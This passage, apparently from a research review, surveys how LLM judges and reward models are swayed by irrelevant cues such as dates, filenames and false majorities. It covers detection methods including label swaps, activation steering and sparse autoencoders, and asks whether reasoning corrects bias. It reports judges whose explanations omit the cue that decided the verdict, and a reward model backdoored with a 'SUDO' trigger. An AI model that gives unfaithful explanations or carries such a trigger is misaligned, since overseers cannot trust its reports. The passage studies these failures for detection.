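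For the same question, one model can settle on its answer before writing its reasoning while another settles on it during the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that, on recall questions, probes could generally predict DeepSeek-R1's answers earlier than those of smaller models trained to imitate it, perhaps because DeepSeek-R1 stored more of the relevant knowledge in its weights. But Datta and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in another family of models, so size alone doesn't reliably predict how early a model settles on its answer.

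Few of these experiments studied graders. Mukherjee and Sitaram did, covering 64 graders and 14 datasets, but they examined how a verdict forms from layer to layer, not over a page of reasoning. They traced pathways that carry position and length biases. Their edits also changed verdicts at a stage where they could not yet read the verdict directly, so failing to read a verdict does not prove that nothing has influenced it yet.

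Grading includes both kinds of task. Choosing the more polite of two replies resembles judging whether an action is acceptable, so a judge may well have a verdict before it starts to write. Checking a long calculation resembles solving one, so the verdict is more likely to depend on the written steps. These are extrapolations from models that were answering questions, not grading. A direct test would make a judge give a verdict at several points in its reasoning, and would compare probes of the judge's activations with a classifier that saw only the two answers.

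## How can reliance on an irrelevant cue be detected?

Researchers can test whether an irrelevant cue affected a grader's verdict by changing the cue and comparing verdicts, or by looking for the cue's influence in the grader's activations. Knowing when the grader reached its verdict does not reveal whether the cue affected it.

### Swapping labels

Let *x* be the text that a judge evaluates and *c* a cue attached to it, such as a label naming the author. A judge that ignores the cue satisfies the invariance condition

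P(verdict = v | x, c) = P(verdict = v | x, c′)

for every verdict *v* and any two values of the cue, *c* and *c*′. In words, changing the cue while the text stays fixed should leave the distribution of verdicts unchanged. The condition is about probabilities because many judges give different verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, use a weaker version, which requires only that the average score stays the same. A judge could pass the weaker test even if a label raised the scores of some answers and lowered those of others.

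The simplest test is to swap labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs and briefly give a reason. The pairs came from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. Below each pair, the researchers added two invented statements, dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. They then ran the same pairs again with the dates swapped.

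| Date on answer 1 | Date on answer 2 | Times the judge chose answer 1 | Explanations that mention the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1950 | 72 of 100 | 0 |
| 1950 | 2025 | 42 of 100 | 0 |

The verdict shift rate is the difference between the two runs, here 72 − 42 = 30 percentage points. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that mention the cue, here 0%. Each answer stays in the same position in both runs and has each date once, so neither quality nor position can explain the difference.

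Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped. But they calculate it from the totals, where flips in opposite directions cancel out. Either column below would produce the 72 and 42 in the first table.

| Verdicts in the two runs | Fewest possible flips | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 both times | 42 | 35 |
| The answer dated 2025 both times | 30 | 37 |
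| The answer dated 1950 both times | 0 | 7 |
| Answer 2 both times | 28 | 21 |
| **Flipped verdicts** | **30** | **44** |

The true number of flips could be as high as 86. The shift rate is therefore a minimum, and a rate of zero doesn't prove that a judge ignores the cue.

### Do the explanations mention the cue?

A larger, later study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026), tested six judges with labels for the source, the date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It used 100 pairs per condition from ELI5 and another 100 from LitBench, a collection of short creative writing. Both large and small shifts in verdicts occurred, and for each size, judges acknowledged the label frequently in some cases and never in others.

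| Judge | Label | Task | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative writing | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Creative writing | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Explanations | −3 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Date | Creative writing | 9 | 1% |

At least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts on stories changed with the dates, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Reading the explanations alone would not have revealed the problem. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers but still favoured the newer label. It mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations, yet swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed its totals, so a mention does not prove that a label affected the verdict.

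The acknowledgement rate covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. If a label decided 30 verdicts in 100 and the judge mentioned it in exactly those cases, the rate would be only 30%. And the 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations that mention the date may not include every verdict the date decided. A better measure would count mentions only among the pairs whose verdict flipped. The rates of zero are unaffected, because they mean that no flipped verdict came with an acknowledgement.

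The prompt asked for the chosen answer first and the reason second, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The experiment therefore shows that explanations written after a fast verdict can leave out a decisive cue, but not that a judge would also leave it out if it reasoned before choosing.

A judge that can't check every claim in a scientific explanation might reasonably give some weight to a label saying that an expert wrote it, or that it dates from 1950. That reasoning is weaker for a short story, which is no better for being recent. Yet the average shift, ignoring its direction, was larger for creative writing (about 23 points) than for explanations (18 points), and the acknowledgement rate was lower (2% compared with 10%). Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on labels when the standard of quality is less definite.

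### Newer judges

These six judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones are less sensitive to some cues. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, whose verdicts are all fast because these models return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass, without writing text.

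Lukassen and colleagues corrected for random variation by sending the original prompts twice. They define the excess as

E = (share of verdicts that change with the cue) − (share that change on mere repetition).

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on one set of prompts when it received the same prompts again. If a cue had changed 12% of them, that would be only 2.7 points more than repetition alone changed.

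Swapping the order of the answers produced excesses of 37 and 21 points in the two older judges but at most 6 in the newer ones. None of the newer judges showed a clear bias towards answers said to be preferred by most people or written by a famous model. But they reacted to emotional tone and invented citations as strongly as the older judges did. All eight typed decision models were biased by order and tone. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgement, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

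The same experiments show why it matters which answer carries the cue. Typed decision models tended to mark down answers with invented citations. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. A tester who added citations only to worse answers would have concluded that the model was robust, or even that the citation helped it judge.

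A cue can also affect a judge without reversing its verdict. For order, tone, citations and alleged majorities, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Such a shift is harmless if only the verdict counts, but not if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training. Verdicts flipped mostly in close calls. Most cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

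In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested whether a document's filename affects the writing-quality scores that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon give when asked only for a number. He wrote four documents himself and submitted each under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Chen". Each judge scored every combination 152 times. Compared with a neutral filename or Popov's own first name, filenames naming an AI model lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by an average of 0.09 points out of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, but raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12.

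These averages conceal larger effects on individual documents. Gemini 4 Argon's average scores under "Chen" and "Sergey" differed by only 0.05 points, but it gave the exam answer 0.24 points more under "Chen" and a book extract 0.35 points less. The largest difference between two filenames on one document was 0.85 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced it, and it is nearly half the gap between that judge's average scores for the best and worst documents. In a second study with 90 AI-written texts, Popov estimated that only 18% of the filename-related variation in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores was the same across texts, compared with about 63% for the other two judges. An audit that reports only an average could therefore miss most of the effect in one judge and much less of it in another.

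The filename's effect also depended on how the judge received the file. When Popov put the filename in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exam answer an average of 3.56 with a neutral filename and 4.25 with Claude's name. When he uploaded the file instead, in a different software set-up, the averages were 4.77 and 4.49, so Claude's name lowered the score.

Some newer models do pass such tests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used judges from the Claude Opus and GPT families to classify which side a written response had taken. Swapping the order of the options, or giving them neutral labels, never changed a verdict from one side to the other. The task was clear-cut, and the two judges gave the same definite verdict on 97.55% of the responses. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested eleven models on decisions in areas such as hiring. Cues of authority flipped 5.8%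 of decisions, changes of framing 5.0% and demographic details 2.2%. The combined rate was 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.7% for GPT-5.2.

Popov and Lukassen and colleagues did not measure acknowledgement, so their results don't show whether newer judges more often acknowledge the cues that still affect them.

### From changed scores to changed activations

Swaps can show that a cue changes verdicts, but not how. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues traced the effect inside judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. These judges wrote no reasoning by default, so the study examined fast verdicts directly.

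The researchers started with 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, each with an answer from a capable model. They made versions of each answer that differed only in framing. One version came with a note that 87% of reviewers had found the response unhelpful, and another with a note that 92% had found it helpful. Other versions named a strong or an outdated model as the source, or attached a social identity to the author. Four of the seven kinds of cue left the answer's wording unchanged. The other three, length, tone and citations, required some rewriting, and human raters confirmed that the changes to length and tone preserved the quality.

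Unfavourable framing lowered the average score of all seven judges, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable framing had little effect overall, and with Llama-3.1-8B, even the note about satisfied reviewers lowered the average score on every benchmark. A tester therefore cannot assume that a flattering cue will raise scores.

For three open models, Xu and colleagues recorded the activations **h** at the last token of the input. Each framed input x′ has a matching plain input x, so the effect of the framing is

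Δ**h** = **h**(x′) − **h**(x).

They kept the pairs in which the framing had clearly moved the score, using a threshold of two points, and summarised these differences as a single direction **v**. In a second approach, they trained a classifier to separate plain inputs from strongly affected ones and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The directions from the two approaches had a cosine of 0.55 to 0.65, so they were similar but not identical. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and unrelated ones in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0.

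The researchers then added **v** to the judges' activations on plain inputs, which reproduced the biased scores, and subtracted it from their activations on framed inputs, which brought the scores close to their original level. Random vectors of the same size changed the scores at most a tenth as much. Steering in both directions is a stronger check than steering in one, because a change that merely damaged the judge might lower its scores but would be unlikely to restore the original ones.

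To test whether the direction lowers scores in general, with no special link to the cue, Xu and colleagues replaced the direction for one cue with the direction for another. The substitute was 2 to 2.5 times less effective than the right direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more effective than a random one. The directions seem to be partly specific to each cue and partly shared, and the shared part could be a general tendency to mark answers down. Xu and colleagues say only that pushing along the direction is enough to produce biased scores. The judge may normally produce them in another way.

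They also tested whether activations could identify bad scores in advance. They trained a simple predictor on six benchmarks to recognise inputs whose score had fallen by at least one point. On three new benchmarks, its AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A more complex predictor scored higher on the original six benchmarks (0.93) but lower on the new ones (0.75), apparently because it had learned details specific to the original six.

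The text reader had no training examples, so some of the predictor's advantage over it may come from training rather than access to activations. The test also used new benchmarks but familiar kinds of cue, so it didn't measure how well the predictor would detect the effect of an unfamiliar one.

### Sparse autoencoders and unstable preferences

The method of Xu and colleagues requires matched inputs for each cue. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into many candidate features without anyone specifying a cue in advance. This breakdown helps because a single activation usually helps represent several concepts at once, which makes raw activations hard to interpret.

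A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector **h** as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

**z** = ReLU(W₁**h** + **b**₁), **ĥ** = W₂**z** + **b**₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector **z** has far more entries than **h**, but most of them should be zero for any given input. Training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁,

where the first term penalises errors in reconstructing **h** and the second penalises using many entries of **z**, or large values, to do it. Each entry of **z** is called a feature. Ideally it corresponds to one recognisable concept, but nothing in the training guarantees this.

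*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the technique to four reward models. The experiments take pairs of answers that a model ranked correctly and alter the wording until the ranking reverses, while trying to ensure that the originally better answer is still better. One method appends a warning to the better answer and a phrase such as "this response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. Another uses GPT-4o to replace the words that most affect the score with words of similar meaning. The fourth model was trained on deliberately poisoned data, and the word "SUDO" in the prompt could reverse its preferences.

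To find what had changed, the researchers computed each feature's gap between the two answers,

d_j = |z_j(better) − z_j(worse)|.

A feature counts as unstable if its average gap changes by more than a set amount when the wording changes. A classifier trained on these gaps separated altered pairs from originals very well. On paraphrased conversations, its AUC was 0.988 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.554 for the same kind of classifier trained on raw activations. Skywork is a leading open reward model, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists it as highly susceptible to several biases.

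The raw activations still contained the information, because the autoencoder computes its features from them. The experiment averaged the activations over all the words of an answer before classifying them, which may have blurred the effect of a few changed words. The autoencoder processed each word separately before the averaging.

Another possible explanation for the high AUC is that the classifier may have learned to recognise rewritten text instead of unstable preferences, since every altered pair was one whose ranking had reversed. Xu and colleagues measured these two abilities separately. Their AUC was about 0.97 for telling framed inputs from plain ones, even though many of the framed inputs had kept their original score, and 0.82 for predicting which scores would fall. The classifier's AUC of 0.988 is closer to the first result.

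Changing the features provides better evidence that they matter. In the poisoned model, suppressing the features most activated by the trigger restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the affected conversations. For the Skywork model on paraphrased answers, the same method restored only 29.5% and reversed 14.2% of the rankings that had been correct before any alteration. A learned correction to the score recovered 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but 20.5% of the paraphrased ones. A trigger or stock phrase seems to act through a small set of features, while the effect of many small word changes is spread more widely and is harder to remove.

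### What each method can miss

| Method | What a positive result establishes | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the cue | The cue changes verdicts | Cues nobody thought to test, and opposite effects that cancel out |
| Reading the explanation | The judge mentioned the cue | Influence that the explanation leaves out |
| Linear probe | The activations contain information about the cue | Whether the judge uses that information |
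| Steering | Changing the activations changes verdicts | Whether the judge normally works this way |
| Sparse autoencoder | Certain features change with the input | Effects spread over many features, or absent from the dictionary |

Only swapping tests the invariance condition directly. The other methods depend on swapping, because a developer needs to know which verdicts a cue has changed before looking for the cause. Swapping works best for labels, filenames and the order of answers, which a tester can change without altering the text being judged. Tone and style are harder to swap, since a rewrite that changes them may also change how clear or convincing the answer is. Human ratings of the rewritten answers can detect such changes, but they add expense.

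Methods that examine a model's activations can reveal influences that a swap misses, such as an input that moves a judge towards a different verdict but not far enough to change it. They can also flag individual verdicts for review, as in the experiment on unseen benchmarks. But companies that sell models through an online service usually don't provide access to activations.

Other methods try to explain a verdict by estimating how much each part of the input or the network contributed to it. One common method produces a heatmap showing how strongly each region of an image contributed. Another examines the network's individual neurons. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a neuron spurious score, which estimates how much a neuron depends on features that correlate with the label but don't cause it. In image networks of two designs, the spurious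 features were only partly separate from the others, and how separate they were depended on the design. Switching off the neurons with the highest scores could therefore remove useful information and still leave some of the shortcut behind.

### Which methods worked on image classifiers?

Explanation methods are meant to find cues that nobody has thought to test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether they do this for image classifiers, and also tested several methods for removing a known shortcut.

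They deliberately made the conditions hard. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images (used to choose between versions of a model), and the cue matched the label in up to 98% of a class's images. Each rare combination of cue and label had only eight training images and two validation images. In one dataset, the classifier had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the cue was the brightness of the background. The ordinary classifier was right on 97.5% of the validation images but on only 51.1% of a test set in which all four combinations of cue and label were equally common.

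Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the parts of each image the network relied on and then groups similar heatmaps. If the network relied on a watermark in one group of images, a person looking through the groups can notice the shortcut. The method gave usable groups for five of the nine dataset versions and was consistently accurate only for the squares. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the groups by hand. They already knew which cue to look for, and someone who didn't would probably have done worse.

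SpRAy also grouped images by the wrong features. In photographs of faces, the intended cue was the person's sex, but the groups often followed the background colour. In images of tissue, they followed a black bar on a few slides instead of the colouring that distinguished two hospitals. These features may have been real shortcuts that arose by chance in the small samples, but the researchers had no labels to check this. Nor did the clarity of the heatmaps reliably indicate whether the groups were useful. Clear heatmaps of faces often led to useless groups, while less readable heatmaps of squares led to accurate ones.

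Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best among the methods for fixing shortcuts. It makes a small edit that changes the verdict and then examines what the edit altered, whereas a swap changes a chosen cue to see whether the verdict changes.

1. An image generator edits each training image just enough to change the classifier's verdict.
2. A teacher, meant to be a human expert, decides whether the right answer has changed too.
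3. If it has not, the classifier responded to something irrelevant. The edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data.

The table compares this method with two others on five of the nine versions. It gives average accuracy, in per cent, across the four combinations of cue and label. The other two methods received the correct cue labels.

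| Task and cue | Before correction | Last layer retrained | Cue's direction removed | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital colouring | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.4 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 83.9 |

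The counterfactual method had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine versions, but it did not help on one version of the tissue images. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the edited slides were realistic. The experiment also replaced the human expert with a second classifier trained on unbiased data, and such a classifier would be hard to get in practice. Bender had helped to develop the method, so independent tests would be valuable.

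Retraining the last layer, which had worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues, often made little difference here. Delzer and Bender retrained it on a subset of the original training images, which the networks had mostly memorised, so there were few errors left to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using separate images. The method worked much better on the follicles, where there were 93 images for each combination instead of eight.

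Having so few validation images made it hard to choose the best version of a model, even for methods that could work. With two images for a rare combination, measured accuracy on it could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a poor version could get both right by chance. When the researchers used SpRAy's imperfect labels, choosing the best version for the follicles became little better than choosing at random.

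Developers who test graders for reliance on labels can avoid this shortage because they can attach any label to any text. Popov's first study collected 10,944 scores for about $36. Rare combinations are harder to produce when the cue is part of the content, such as an answer's style, so the difficulties with the image classifiers are likely to recur.

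## Does reasoning correct a biased first verdict or defend it?

The swap tests that show whether a judge relies on a cue can also show how reasoning affects that reliance. Researchers run the same swap twice on the same model, once asking for the verdict alone and once letting the model reason first.

One hypothesis is that reasoning corrects the first verdict. As the model writes, it considers things the first verdict ignored, and it changes the verdict if they point the other way. If so, a biasing cue should change fewer verdicts when the model reasons, especially on tasks where written steps can settle the answer. The other hypothesis is that reasoning defends the first verdict, because the model's early leaning affects which points it writes down and how it weighs them. If so, the cue should change much the same verdicts as it does without reasoning, and the model should justify them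 with reasons other than the cue.

Totals alone can't separate these hypotheses. Suppose a cue changes 10 verdicts in 100 both with and without reasoning. These may be the same ten verdicts, as the second hypothesis predicts, or reasoning may have corrected all ten and let the cue change ten others. Few studies track individual cases, which is necessary to tell the difference.

### Judges that reason before they choose

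The clearest evidence that reasoning corrects a biased first verdict comes from Qwen 3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a chain of thought. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small versions on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On a multilingual version of the test, the average score was 84.45% with reasoning and 75.57% without. The table gives English results, also in percentages, for the largest of the three, which has four billion weights.

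| Type of comparison | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Verdicts that survive a change of order, without reasoning | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 96.1 | 76.4 | 96.4 |

Reasoning helped most where the judge could check something. In mathematics and code, it raised accuracy by 19 points and almost removed the effect of order, but in ordinary chat it made little difference to either.

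Jayarao and colleagues also added other cues, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, a label naming an answer's author, or an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. Averaged over six kinds of cue, the judge kept its verdict about 85% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. The gain was largest, at nearly 10 points, when another model had padded the worse answer. It was smallest, at 2 points, for labels naming the author, and on both kinds of chat the judge was slightly less consistent under these labels when it reasoned. These figures count every changed verdict, including any that would have changed if the judge had simply been asked again.

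Reasoning can't supply a standard that the judge lacks. Whether a chatbot should refuse a request depends partly on its developer's policy, which a judge can't work out by reasoning. On safety comparisons, the same model scored 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no reasoning, but 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning.

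*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports a similar division in its case analysis. Judges benefited from reasoning when they had to verify intermediate steps, as in mathematics and programming. When the right choice was apparent on the surface, as in factual recall, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed. In some other cases, reasoning made the verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

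More recent judges show the same unevenness. *OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026) is a benchmark that asks judges to assess an AI agent's progress as it operates a computer. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 97.0% at identifying the subgoal an agent was pursuing, close to the human score of 98.4%. Judges generally did better with more reasoning on most measures. But when they had to decide whether a subgoal was feasible, more reasoning generally lowered the scores of GPT-5.6-Sol and a related model, apparently because they overestimated what was possible. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that feasibility may be more subjective, since it is often unclear whether a task is impossible or nobody has found a way to do it yet. Some models also did better with no reasoning than with a little.

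### A false majority

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with Llama 3.3 itself. Each model judged which answer was better in pairs drawn from four collections of human preferences. The researchers then added a false statement that most people favoured the worse answer.

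DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one collection, Emerton-DPO, fell from 73% to 37%, so reasoning did not make it immune. But comparing each reasoning model with its ordinary relative in Wang and colleagues' results contradicts their conclusion that the reasoning models were no more robust. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Collection | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b (reasoning) |
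|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 45 | 36 | 56 | 44 |
| Orca-DPO | 36 | 17 | 32 | 35 |
| Py-DPO | 30 | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| Truthy-DPO | 19 | 13 | 28 | 20 |

The reasoning models followed the false majority somewhat less, though they still often followed it. The reasoning model lost fewer points in seven of the eight comparisons; the exception was R1-70b on Orca-DPO. On average, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 21 points and DeepSeek-V3 about 33, while R1-70b lost 28 and Llama 3.3 lost 37.

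The conclusion that reasoning brings no improvement looks stronger if GPT-4o is included, because it lost only 4 to 11 points without reasoning before it answered. Differences in training can evidently matter more than whether a judge reasons. They also limit the comparisons within families, because DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in their training as well as in whether they write a chain of thought.

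Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning and found that the models often began by evaluating the answers independently, then noticed that the supposed majority disagreed, and gradually revised their criteria until they agreed with it. This fits neither hypothesis well. If the opening sentences reflect the model's first leaning, that leaning was sound, and the majority cue took effect during the reasoning.

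Warning the judge about bias helped, but the best kind of warning depended on the task. On Truthy-DPO, average accuracy under the false majority was 47%. It rose to 57% when the prompt asked judges to check themselves for bias, to 66% when it named the particular biases to avoid, and to 74% when it included worked examples. On chemistry questions, the general request raised accuracy from 50% to 58%, while naming the biases lowered it to 48%. A judge that can work out the chemistry may only need to be asked to check its answer. When judging preferences, it may first need to be told to ignore popularity, since what most people like is some evidence of what a typical person would like.

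### Text that sounds like thinking

The same study found that reasoning models tended to prefer whichever answer came last. DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer in Emerton-DPO 85% of the time when it came second, compared with 60% when it came first. Wang and colleagues suspected that these models had learned from examples in which a conclusion follows long deliberation, and so treated a later answer as more considered. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the preference for the second answer grew.

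They call this superficial reflection bias. The inserted words contain no information about either answer, so they are a cue in the strict sense. If the explanation is right, training on reasoning creates this shortcut. Such phrases would often precede a better answer in the training data, but anyone can write them in front of a bad one.

However, DeepSeek-V3 has the same tendency without writing a chain of thought, and its preference for the second answer was even stronger on Emerton-DPO (93% against 39%). Reasoning therefore can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues point to training data the DeepSeek models may share.

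Reasoning written by another model can also sway a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asked judges whether answers were correct, with or without showing them the reasoning behind each answer. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, seeing the reasoning raised the share it accepted from 63.8% to 93.6% but lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 41.2%. The published error rates imply that only about 36% of the answers were correct. With the reasoning shown, the judge accepted nearly all of both the correct and the wrong answers.

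A judge reading its own chain of thought is in a partly similar position. If fluent reasoning makes it more likely to accept a conclusion, a weak but fluent argument for its first leaning could strengthen that leaning. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

### Stereotypes in the reasoning

Several studies of social bias use BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one question, a Muslim and a Mormon both run from the scene shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model is asked who probably planted it. The text doesn't settle this, so the right answer is "not enough info". A small reasoning model first wrote that the context gave too little information. It then brought up an association between Muslims and terrorism and answered "Muslim person".

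The example comes from *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, in which Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 with related non-reasoning models. They conclude that reasoning improves accuracy without reducing bias and often amplifies stereotypes, but their figures for ambiguous questions give little support to the claim that it amplifies stereotypes. Their bias score covers only answers that wrongly named a person, and by their formula it is the share of those answers that went *against* the stereotype.

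| Model | Correctly answered "not enough info" | Wrong answers that went against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 34% |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 95% | 51% |

On this definition, the score improved for the larger pair and worsened slightly for the smaller one. Multiplying the rates of the two kinds of failure gives the share of all ambiguous questions that received a stereotyped answer. For the smaller pair, that share is about 8% (0.18 × 0.44) without reasoning and 5% with it. For the larger pair, it falls from about 4.6% to 2.5%. The paper's wording sometimes suggests that a high score means more bias. If it does, the share still falls by half for the smaller pair and stays at about 2.5% for the larger one. Neither reading shows reasoning producing many more stereotyped answers overall.

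Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step for bias. On questions about age, wrong answers came with more biased steps than right ones. When the researchers removed the biased steps and gave the remaining reasoning to an ordinary model, it answered more accurately. This suggests that the biased steps affected the answers, but a step that contains a stereotype may also state the wrong answer. Removing it could then help simply because the model no longer sees that answer.

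Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to catch a biased answer. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested five language models on the BBQ bias benchmark and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 in most cases. A correlation of 0.6 would account for 36% of the variation, so the link is real, but many biased answers come with reasoning that looks unbiased. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was biased, and its mistakes would weaken the measured correlation.

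Prompting the models to think step by step made some more biased and others less. Adding unbiased thoughts to the prompt reduced bias in all five models, and adding biased thoughts increased it. So written reasoning can influence a model's answer, even when the reasoning the model writes on its own doesn't reveal its bias.

Reasoning also reduces some models' bias on implicit association tests, which are adapted from tests of people's automatic links between social groups and qualities. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, offer two explanations. The model's explicit values may guide the response from the start, or the model may begin with the stereotyped response and suppress it before answering. Reasoning would correct a first verdict only in the second case, and their results don't show which occurs.

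### Following each case

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tracked individual cases in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* They tested three open reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and switched off their reasoning by inserting an empty chain of thought. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a customer would miss a credit card payment. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the person's sex or race. The table sorts 41,404 such pairs by whether the two versions received the same answer.

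| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer without reasoning** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| **Different answers without reasoning** | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning resolved 620 differences and created 3,508 new ones. New differences outnumbered resolved ones in all nine combinations of model and task. Pan and colleagues report similar ratios for two models from other families.

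The imbalance arises partly because only 688 pairs differed at first, so reasoning could resolve at most 688 differences but could create over 40,000. Reasoning resolved 90% of the original differences, but this is not strong evidence of correction, because pairs that had differed were about as likely to differ afterward (9.9%) as pairs that had agreed (8.6%). Overall, then, the first verdicts were poor predictors of which pairs would differ after reasoning. If reasoning mainly defended first verdicts, far more of the original differences should have survived. The one clear exception was Qwen3-32B's income predictions, where 30% of the original differences survived and 7% of the other pairs developed new ones.

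The differences that reasoning created don't all indicate prejudice. In 1,638 of them, only the version describing a man or a white defendant received a yes, and in 1,870 only the other version did. A split this even could arise if any small change of wording can send a long chain of thought in a new direction. The researchers removed random variation by always taking the model's most probable next word, but a comparison with a neutral change, such as another first name that suggests the same gender and race, would have helped to separate bias from general instability. Bias looks more likely in some cases. For example, QwQ-32B predicted that only the non-white version of a defendant would reoffend in 269 pairs, and that only the white version would in 82.

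Pan and colleagues also made the models answer at ten points during their reasoning. In pairs where reasoning created a difference, the models typically kept their initial answer for one version and drifted away from it for the other. The average gap between the two versions' probabilities of a yes grew from 0.024 without reasoning to 0.835 at the end. The models were therefore very confident in many answers that depended on a person's sex or race, so trusting only confident verdicts would not have filtered these out.

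### Hiring and lending

A benefit of reasoning can easily disappear, as decisions about job applicants show. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the same résumés under names associated with different races and genders. All prompts included instructions against bias, which seemed to work in a simple test. But when the researchers added a description of a real company, Meta, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever bias emerged, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

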